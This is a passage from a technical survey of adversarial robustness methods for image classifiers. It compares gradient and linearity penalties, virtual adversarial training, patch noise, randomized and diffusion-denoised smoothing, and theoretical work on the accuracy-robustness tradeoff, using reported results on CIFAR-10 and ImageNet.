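On the wide network, the curvature penalty lowered clean accuracy by 4 points more than adversarial training did and gave less robustness. On the smaller network, it gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training but much less robustness, so that comparison is inconclusive. The robustness did not appear to come from gradient masking, since PGD with 100 steps lowered the wide network's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack without gradients was less effective than PGD.

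Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the attacker's budget:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

An attack can change the loss by at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L| + \gamma$, so they penalised both terms. Measuring $\gamma$ also reveals when high confidence makes a network's gradient misleadingly small. Suppose the correct class leads by 12 at the image and trails by 12 at the edge of the budget, with the lead changing at a steady rate. Based on the gradient at the image, the attack should raise the loss by about 0.00015, but it actually raises it by 12, so $\gamma$ is about 12.

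Qin and colleagues showed that, for cross-entropy, a small $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term, as long as the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and a quadratic approximation to the loss holds. This is because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so the loss can stay close to linear around an image only if the scores do not change much there.

Computing $\gamma$ takes a search, so this method is a hybrid of a penalty and adversarial training, but the search can be short. Two-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left a robust accuracy of 0% under the strongest attack tested, because the network had learned a jagged loss surface on which a two-step search failed to find adversarial examples. With a two-step search and a penalty on $\gamma$ alone, robust accuracy was 44.5%.

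On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method reached 86.3% clean and 52.8% robust accuracy, compared with 85.3% and 49.8% for adversarial training of the same network. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 72.7% and 47.0%, compared with 69.2% and 39.7%. The ImageNet figures come from only 1,000 images, but the 7-point gap in robustness is too large to be due to chance. Adversarial training evidently loses more clean accuracy than robustness requires, at least 3.5 points more on ImageNet, so it is a lenient standard for judging other methods.

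This advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255. The linearity penalty lowered clean accuracy to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training, and robust accuracy was about 6% for both. Qin and colleagues saw parts of objects from other classes superimposed on the original images after the attack, and they suggested that the budget was too large for the task.

### A strong gradient penalty on a transformer

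Five years later, a plain gradient penalty came close to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used a Swin transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information between neighbouring ones. They started from a trained network and continued for 100 passes through the data with the loss

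$$0.8\,L + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{0.225}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4}{255}.$$

The network receives pixel values divided by 0.225, so $\varepsilon/0.225$ is the attacker's budget in the network's input units. The ratio of the two weights is 1.5, so to first order this loss is proportional to the loss under an attack of 6/255, which is 1.5 times the budget the network was meant to withstand.

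They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and adversarial training lowered it by 7.0. The penalised network was also 4.5 points less robust at 4/255, so its slightly higher clean accuracy does not show that the penalty loses less accuracy for the same robustness. A network adversarially trained on smaller perturbations might match the penalised network's robustness and have higher clean accuracy than either network.

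Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested a stronger penalty. They raised the weight on the gradient from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight on the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6, so the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2.3. After 30 more passes through the training data, robust accuracy had risen by 0.9 points to 52.48%, and clean accuracy had fallen by about 1.5 points to roughly 76.2%. Adversarial training was better on both measures, so at this strength the penalty reduced clean accuracy by at least 1 point more than adversarial training did.

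These robust accuracies are more credible than the earlier ones. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack fooled the penalised network on only 0.02% more of the images, and adding further attacks fooled it on 0.08% more. Attacks built on the adversarially trained network fooled the penalised network less often than attacks built on the penalised network itself. One would expect the opposite if the penalised network's gradients were a poor guide for attacks.

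The penalty also needed less computation. A training step took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training.

The remaining gap in robustness is consistent with the curvature explanation. At clean images, the two robust networks had gradients with the same average length, 0.31, and similar average curvatures, 0.79 and 0.75, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. A strong enough gradient penalty had thus removed nearly all the curvature at these points too. But as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images in the direction of an attack, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the other robust network. As a result, the penalised network was only 0.4 points less robust at 1/255, but 1.2 points less at 2/255 and 4.5 points less at 4/255, as the table shows.

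They also tried penalising the gradient at perturbed images instead of clean ones. With weak Gaussian noise, this raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points and left clean accuracy practically unchanged. With attacked images, robust accuracy was 56.49%, slightly higher than with adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 76.62%, slightly lower.

The networks also differed on images they mislabelled. The adversarially trained network nearly always had large gradients on these images, whereas the penalised network often had small ones. This is expected from a penalty that weighs most heavily on mislabelled images, as in the one-dimensional example. Flattening the loss around a wrong answer does not improve robust accuracy, so part of the penalty's effect is wasted.

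Penalising only the direction of the gradient gave lower clean and robust accuracy than penalising its length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the gradient of a likely class's score was largest at the edges in the image, with no limit on the gradient's length. The network reached 76.80% clean and 35.02% robust accuracy, the latter still far above the ordinary network's zero.

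On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, against 69.81% and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalty's 8-point advantage in clean accuracy probably comes more from how the adversarial baseline was trained than from the penalty itself. That baseline is weak, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues listed 79.4% clean accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

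### Why training failed with ReLU

The Swin transformer uses smooth activation functions, while most earlier networks used ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the ReLU units in a trained ResNet-50 with either GeLU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, or SiLU, which computes $x/(1+e^{-x})$. Both curves look like a ReLU with its corner rounded off.

The replacement alone reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each version, including the one with ReLU. They then trained every version for 50 passes, either adversarially or with a gradient penalty that had the same weight as the ordinary loss.

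| Activation | Clean, gradient penalty | Robust, gradient penalty | Clean, adversarial | Robust, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised clean accuracy by 43 points and robust accuracy by 23 when training used the gradient penalty, whereas the choice of activation made a difference of one or two points with adversarial training.

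A single ReLU unit illustrates why training with a gradient penalty can fail. Let the output be $v\max(0, wx+b)$. Its slope with respect to the input is $vw$ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Changing $b$ can remove the slope by switching the unit off, but the derivative of the slope with respect to $b$ is zero in both states, so a penalty on the slope contributes nothing to the gradient for $b$. With a smooth activation $\phi$, the slope is $vw\,\phi'(wx+b)$, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is $vw\,\phi''(wx+b)$. This derivative is nonzero near the switching point, so gradient descent can use the penalty to adjust $b$ there.

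In a deep ReLU network, most weights affect which later units are on, and the penalty's derivatives leave out all these effects. A training step can switch many units at once and make the penalty jump in a way its derivatives don't capture. The ordinary loss causes less trouble because it is continuous, even though it has corners. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that Taylor's theorem need not hold for the penalty in a ReLU network, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

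The collapse therefore looks like a failure of optimisation. Adversarial training found weights for the same ReLU network that gave 59% clean and 32% robust accuracy, so the network can be reasonably accurate and robust. This does not quite prove that such weights also minimise the penalised loss. But smooth networks collapsed in a similar way when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started with too high a learning rate, or used an optimiser that does not adapt its step size to each weight. The accuracy a network must give up to be robust does not depend on the learning rate.

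Some of the older negative results may have the same cause. If a strong penalty ruined a ReLU network's accuracy, the measured drop included the effect of failed training, and smoothness alone might have lowered accuracy much less. However, the experiment above tested ReLU at only one penalty strength and with one training recipe, and ReLU networks do not always collapse. Finlay and Oberman trained them successfully at $\lambda = 1$. Their method may have helped because it takes a short step along the gradient and compares actual loss values, which change continuously even when units switch.

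Smooth activations do not remove the accuracy loss either. The public ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean ImageNet images, so the GeLU version lost roughly 16 points with the penalty, and adversarial training lost about one point more. The Swin transformer lost only 6 to 7 points at the same perturbation size, with twice as many passes through the data. The loss from withstanding perturbations of 4/255 thus depended far more on the network and its training than on which of the two defences was used.

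## Smoothing only the directions that matter

If part of the accuracy loss comes from smoothing every direction equally, smoothing only the directions an attacker would use should reduce accuracy less. The most direct test supports this prediction, but only at strengths chosen for high clean accuracy. Methods that confine the noise to part of the image, vary its level or remove it before classification also keep more clean accuracy, though mostly for reasons other than direction.

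### Random directions and the most sensitive one

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, compared two penalties that differ only in the direction they test. Both measure how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the input moves by $r$:

$$D(r) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x+r)} .$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same and positive otherwise. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

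Because $D$ has its minimum at $r = 0$, its gradient there is zero, and for small changes $D(r) \approx \tfrac12 r^\top H r$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of $D$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. Random perturbation training moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, while virtual adversarial training moves it the same distance in the direction that changes the predictions most. On average, the two penalties are

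$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2d}\sum_i \lambda_i \ \text{ (random direction)}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1 \ \text{ (most sensitive direction)}.$$

Random perturbation training therefore penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training penalises only the largest one. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* derives the same sum for Gaussian noise. This sum matches the trace penalty from the earlier expansion of the loss.

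For small changes, however, the random and worst-case penalties differ mainly in strength. The Hessian equals $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the class scores, so with ten classes at most nine eigenvalues are above zero. With two classes there is only one, and the penalties differ only by the factor $d$. For an MNIST network, the random penalty is between 1/784 and 9/784 of the worst-case penalty at the same $\varepsilon$. Matching the worst-case penalty requires noise up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, which takes the input far from where the approximation holds.

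Virtual adversarial training finds the most sensitive direction by power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector $u$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats if necessary. Each multiplication scales the part of $u$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 and $u$ starts with equal parts of 0.707, one step changes these to 0.995 and 0.100.

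Computing $H$ itself would be too expensive, since for a CIFAR-10 image it has over nine million entries. But the gradient of $D$ is zero at the image, so a single gradient taken a tiny distance $\xi$ away gives the product:

$$Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi u)}{\xi}, \qquad \xi = 10^{-6}.$$

This takes one backpropagation. The method then sets $r = \varepsilon u$, holds it fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce $D(r)$.

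One iteration was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, test error stayed between 14.2% and 14.3% with one, two or four iterations. Miyato and colleagues inferred from this that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the next. It also helps that at most nine eigenvalues are above zero, because the first multiplication removes everything outside their directions.

They trained each kind of network several times on the full labelled datasets and reported the average test error.

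| Training | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing penalty | 1.11% | 6.67% |
| Random direction | 0.84% | 6.30% |
| Most sensitive direction | 0.64% | 5.81% |

Random directions gave a little over half of the improvement on MNIST and a little under half on CIFAR-10. The differences are small but clearly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.07 points. The choice of direction mattered more with fewer labels. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, test error was 6.81% with random directions and 1.36% with the most sensitive one.

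Noisier training does not fully explain why random directions do worse than virtual adversarial training. On MNIST, the penalty's gradient varied up to three times as much, relative to its average, with random directions. Miyato and colleagues therefore averaged nine random draws at each step and gave the random penalty its best weight, which was 7 instead of 1, but it still performed worse. By the formulas above, even with a weight of 7, the random penalty is at most 8% as large as the virtual adversarial penalty for the same network. A larger weight evidently did not improve accuracy, as one would expect if uniform smoothing starts to lower accuracy sooner.

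These experiments do not show which method loses less accuracy when it is strong enough to stop attacks. The researchers chose each method's settings, including its strength, to maximize accuracy on clean validation images, and the resulting networks were not equally robust. They also saw virtual adversarial training over-smooth at larger $\varepsilon$. Ford and colleagues' comparison is more relevant at high strength, since they found that adversarial training gave both higher accuracy and greater robustness than strong noise training.

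An earlier experiment examines more directly how uniform smoothing affects accuracy, but on toy data. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) placed two-dimensional shapes in a 100-dimensional space and trained small networks on 16 points. Random perturbations produced a sensible boundary between two crescents but not between two circles, while virtual adversarial training succeeded on both. They noted that random perturbations can also make predictions very stable around the training points, but do so by flattening the function everywhere, which lowers accuracy.

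### Noise in patches

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) added noise only inside a randomly placed square. On CIFAR-10 they used a square 25 pixels wide, with σ drawn between 0 and 1. Part of the square can fall outside the image, so on average it covers about 40% of the pixels. When they added noise to the whole image, they drew σ between 0 and 0.1.

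| Training | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 94.1% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| Noise in a patch | 96.6% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

Patch noise kept or slightly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though it was up to ten times as strong as whole-image noise. It also reduced the average error on CIFAR-10 images with corruptions other than noise by 14% relative to ordinary training, compared with 0.5% for whole-image noise.

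Fine detail seems to account for the difference. Lopes and colleagues found that training with whole-image noise makes a network's early layers filter out rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. When they kept only the fine detail in the test images, patch-trained networks did about as well as ordinary ones, while networks trained with strong whole-image noise did much worse. This fits the linear example, in which noise hid a sharp but informative feature.

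Patch noise does not target sensitive directions, however. It is isotropic inside the square, and over many images the square reaches every pixel. But it leaves most training images with a clean area in which fine detail is still useful. Adding noise to half of each batch has a similar effect, and Rusak and colleagues found that this preserved ImageNet accuracy but left the network open to attacks at the usual perturbation sizes. Patch-trained networks may well have the same weakness. Lopes and colleagues tested them on corruptions but not on attacks, so their results do not show how much accuracy patch noise loses at equal adversarial robustness.

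### A different noise level for each image

Images far from any class boundary can tolerate more noise than images close to one. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore chose a separate noise level σ for each image by gradient ascent on the certified radius. For each image, the noise is still equally strong in every direction.

| Dataset and choice of σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
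|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same σ for all images | 79.9% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10, σ chosen per image in the vote | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, σ chosen per image in training and the vote | 79.8% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet, same σ for all images | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet, σ chosen per image in the vote | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, σ chosen per image in training and the vote | 67.4% | 58.4% |

Each figure is the best over several training noise levels, so the two accuracies in the same row may come from different networks. Even so, when both training and the vote used a separate σ for each image, certified accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points and clean accuracy barely changed.

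But the usual guarantee doesn't hold for the certified figures, as Súkeník and colleagues showed for noise levels that vary between inputs. The proof assumes that the noise level σ stays the same when an attacker changes the image, but here the changed image gets its own σ. Alfarra and colleagues fixed this by storing past inputs with their labels and certified regions. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, the classifier returns the stored label. If it falls outside but the two regions overlap, the classifier shrinks the new region.

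This guarantees that the classifier never contradicts its own certificates, but it protects an image only if the classifier has already seen the original. If an attacker submits the altered image first, the classifier has no stored certificate to check it against. The researchers found no conflicting regions in their experiments, but this offers little reassurance because unrelated test images usually lie much further apart than the certified radii.

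A network that chooses the noise level can itself be attacked. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang et al., 2024) trained such a selector on CIFAR-10. The selector improved both clean and robust accuracy when the attack targeted only the classifier, but robust accuracy dropped sharply when PGD attacked the selector too. Running the selector on many noisy copies of the input and taking the median of its choices recovered part of the lost robust accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy slightly.

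With this protection, the classifier was still more accurate than smoothing at a fixed σ under PGD attacks of up to 500 steps. But Hase and colleagues do not describe averaging the attack's gradient over many noise draws, so the robust accuracies may be too high. Their certificates, which do not depend on an attack, were close to those for a fixed σ at small radii and worse at larger ones.

### Removing the noise before classifying

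A denoiser can remove most of the noise from an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Salman and colleagues introduced this approach in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) to make randomized smoothing work with classifiers that had never trained on noise. The vote and its certificate stay the same, because the proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one base classifier.

A denoiser shrinks an image much more along some directions than others, even though the noise is equally strong in all of them. For roughly Gaussian data, the best linear denoiser shrinks each direction by a factor like the one in the linear example, so it keeps nearly all of the image along the directions in which images vary most and little along the rest. A neural denoiser can do better because it can adapt to each image, for instance by keeping a sharp edge where there is one.

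Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of Gaussian noise. During training, such a model sees

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. To remove noise of level σ, one finds the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and asks the model for its estimate of the clean image.

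On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues separated the effect of the denoiser from that of extra data. They combined an existing diffusion model with a Wide ResNet, both trained only on CIFAR-10. They also tried a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. The table compares these with SmoothAdv, which combines noise and attacks in training. Fine-tuning means training the classifier further on denoised images. For each radius, the table shows results for the noise level with the highest certified accuracy.

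| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy, setting for radius 0.5 | Certified at 0.5 | Clean accuracy, setting for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | No | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57.4% | 38.3% |
| Denoiser, Wide ResNet | No | 83.8% | 55.7% | 65.8% | 26.1% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned Wide ResNet | No | 85.9% | 63.8% | 74.5% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser, transformer | Yes | 88.1% | 63.0% | 77.0% | 32.1% |
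| Denoiser, fine-tuned transformer | Yes | 91.2% | 65.5% | 81.5% | 35.5% |

The denoiser preserves much more clean accuracy than SmoothAdv at nearly equal certified accuracy, even without extra images. At radius 1, the fine-tuned Wide ResNet's certified accuracy is 2 points lower than SmoothAdv's, but its clean accuracy is 17 points higher. Network size may explain some of the difference, since the denoiser and the Wide ResNet together have about 86 million weights.

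This supports the prediction about direction only indirectly, because the final classifier still votes over isotropic noise of the same strength. A single network trained on noisy images could in principle learn to denoise them too, and a separate denoiser adds no information about the particular image. So the gain shows that earlier noise-trained networks fell well short of the accuracy that isotropic smoothing allows. Much of their accuracy loss came from how poorly they had learned to classify noisy images, not from the vote itself.

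The ImageNet result depends more on a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a transformer that had 88.6% clean accuracy before smoothing. At σ = 0.25, it reached 82.8% clean accuracy, and 71.1% of images were certified at radius 0.5. Plain noise training with a ResNet-50 gives 67% and 49%, but an ordinary ResNet-50 has only about 76% clean accuracy even without noise training or smoothing. The transformer lost about 6 points of clean accuracy and the ResNet-50 about 9, so most of the 16-point difference in clean accuracy was there before smoothing.

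Strong noise remains a problem. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet without fine-tuning reached only 33.2% clean accuracy under the vote, compared with 47% for plain noise training. Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models invent details when an image is very noisy, and these details can belong to another class. Repeating the usual random denoising steps made this worse, because each step adds fresh noise and destroys information.

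A denoising procedure that takes several steps without adding noise raised the same Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1, but by less than 4 points at σ = 0.25. Because the classifier and the noise were unchanged, this is further evidence that part of the loss at high noise comes from imperfect denoising.

Later work has focused on the remaining weaknesses of denoised smoothing. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier because, according to the paper, the quality of the classifier that follows the denoiser largely limits the method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the images the classifier was trained on.

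*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same 88.6% classifier on ImageNet and confirms that additional random denoising steps lower clean accuracy. Combining five denoised versions of each noisy image, instead of using just one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. So averaging can make the classifier more consistent on easy images without making it more accurate overall.

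### Noise at test time and the averaged attack

The highest recent figures for a defence with test-time noise come from *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026), but they depend on how well the attack handled the noise. *DIGN* freezes the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, inserts small trainable units before the activations and trains these units on attacked images with added noise of σ = 0.1. At test time, the system adds fresh noise, smooths the image with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter and makes a single prediction without a vote.

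| Network, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained starting network | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| With trained units and noise | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| With trained units, noise and filter | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| With trained units, noise removed at test time | 81.9% | 37.4% |

If the reported results hold, the method raises robust accuracy by 29 points without lowering clean accuracy or using extra training images. Ye and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over the noise, using 20 draws per step and the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. It is unclear whether 20 draws are enough.

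The paper's own measurements suggest that 20 noise draws are too few to estimate the average input gradient accurately without the filter. Gradients from different draws at the same image were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, the component they share makes up about a thousandth of each gradient's squared length. An average over 20 draws then has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true average gradient, and reaching 0.7 takes about 1,000 draws. For a network with noise but no trained units, the average cosine between draws was 0.43, so 20 draws are enough to reach about 0.97.

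Accuracy also kept falling as more draws strengthened the attack. Under 20-step PGD without the filter, accuracy was 74.9% with 5 draws, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% to 79.7% between 5 and 30 draws. The smaller drop could mean that the filter makes the network more robust, or that gradients through 50 filter passes are less useful to the attack. Ye and colleagues had also chosen the filter's settings to maximise accuracy under PGD with 20 draws.

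Two other attacks gave similar results. One searched without gradients and reduced accuracy to 75.7%, but it averaged only 20 noisy predictions per query and had at most 5,000 queries per image. The other switched the noise off while it searched and reduced accuracy to 75.8%, but it treated the filter as passing gradients through unchanged. These results are some evidence of real robustness, though neither attack makes up for the small number of noise draws in the main attack.

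Without the noise, the adapted network is less robust than the one it started from (last row of the table), so the apparent gain depends entirely on randomness at test time. A stronger attack could substantially reduce the 76.1%, which is best read as an upper limit. The result does not yet show that noise can provide this much robustness without lowering accuracy.

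## How much accuracy any robust classifier must give up

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about why. Some argue that the data can make a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. Others argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but current methods, datasets or networks are too limited to produce it. For standard image datasets at the usual perturbation budgets, the evidence mostly supports the second view, though nobody has trained such a classifier.

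### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One reliable feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

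A single weak feature predicts the label hardly better than a guess, but the average of all of them has the same sign as the label with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt{d})$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, this probability is $\Phi(3) = 99.87\%$.

The attacker may change every feature by $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features have the same distribution as in the other class. The reliable feature is $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

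To prove the trade-off, let $u$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature matches the label, and $v$ its error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature does not. The overall clean error is $pu + (1-p)v$.

Consider an attacked input whose reliable feature matches its label $y$. Its weak features now look like those of class $-y$, so the classifier cannot distinguish it from a clean input of class $-y$ with a misleading reliable feature. On such clean inputs the classifier outputs $y$ only by mistake, which happens with probability $v$. By the same argument, it outputs the correct label with probability $u$ when the reliable feature does not match. Since $p$ is at least one half,

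$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; pv + (1-p)u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(pu + (1-p)v\big).$$

Robust accuracy is therefore at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. With the values of $d$ and $\eta$ above, the best possible clean accuracy is 99.95%. A classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy must therefore give up about 5 points of clean accuracy, and more training data would not reduce this loss.

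Noise training does not find the robust classifier for these data. If a learner fits the noisy data perfectly, its clean accuracy stays above 99.9% at every noise level, but its robust accuracy stays below 1%. The noise blurs both the reliable feature and the 10,000 weak ones, and the weak features together still outweigh the reliable one.

### Do images resemble this construction?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, under its definition, the attack in this construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support the objection. After the attack, the weak features typically favour the other class so strongly that, even counting the reliable feature, the odds against the original label are over three million to one. Someone who knew the distribution would conclude that the input belonged to the other class. An attacked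 photograph, by contrast, still looks the same to a person.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that human vision does not settle whether robust classifiers must give up accuracy. People are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a network forced to ignore those features could lose accuracy.

They looked for such features in MNIST by training a linear classifier to tell fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold, much like the best $\ell_\infty$-robust rule in the earlier Gaussian example. On training images, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1% and robust accuracy rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. The test figures for the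 robust classifier can't both be right, because its reported robust accuracy (74.7%) is higher than its clean accuracy (70.1%).

Much of this loss probably comes from the linear model. At the same budget, adversarial training lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy on all ten digits only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 was larger and grew with the attack budget. A small residual network scored 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% when trained against attacks of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues' construction could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of data or a poor training method.

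### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images from different classes come to each other. If any two images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can't turn both into the same image. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances they found. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

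| Dataset | A test image and a training image of another class | Two training images of different classes | Budget $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

All these distances exceed $2\varepsilon$. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

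They then proved that separated classes always allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Suppose that any two classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where the distance runs to the nearest possible member of the class, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of class $y$ has $f_y = 0$, and every other score is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1. The correct score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label does not change.

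For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on such images is "not intrinsic". The theorem does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes have no gap between them because the weak features are Gaussian and can take any value, and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

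### Why existence is not enough

The measured distances between classes don't show that a classifier can learn to be both robust and accurate on new images. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot at some coordinate, which is enough to make their $\ell_\infty$ distance large. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances between classes were still 0.125 among training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both above the required 0.063. By the same argument, a perfectly robust classifier exists for those randomly labeled images too, even though no one could learn to predict random labels for new images.

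The average distances also contain little information about the class. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions, so two classes might come closer in images outside the dataset. They expect such images to be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Even if the classes are separated everywhere, the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of each class, and a learner has only the training images. Using distances to those images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which performs poorly on photographs.

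Smoothness around the training images isn't enough either, because a boundary can be far from every training image and still pass close to a test image. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. Under a 10-step attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images but only 43.5% on test images. The network fit the training images well even under attack, so most of its test errors came from failing to generalise.

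The gradient penalty failed differently in the same comparison. The network trained with it had 80.7% clean and 21.3% robust accuracy on test images, and its robust accuracy was only about 25% even on training images. Near test images, its scores changed about as slowly as those of the adversarially trained network. The penalized network's lower robustness fits the earlier point that slowly changing scores help only if the correct class scores far enough above the others.

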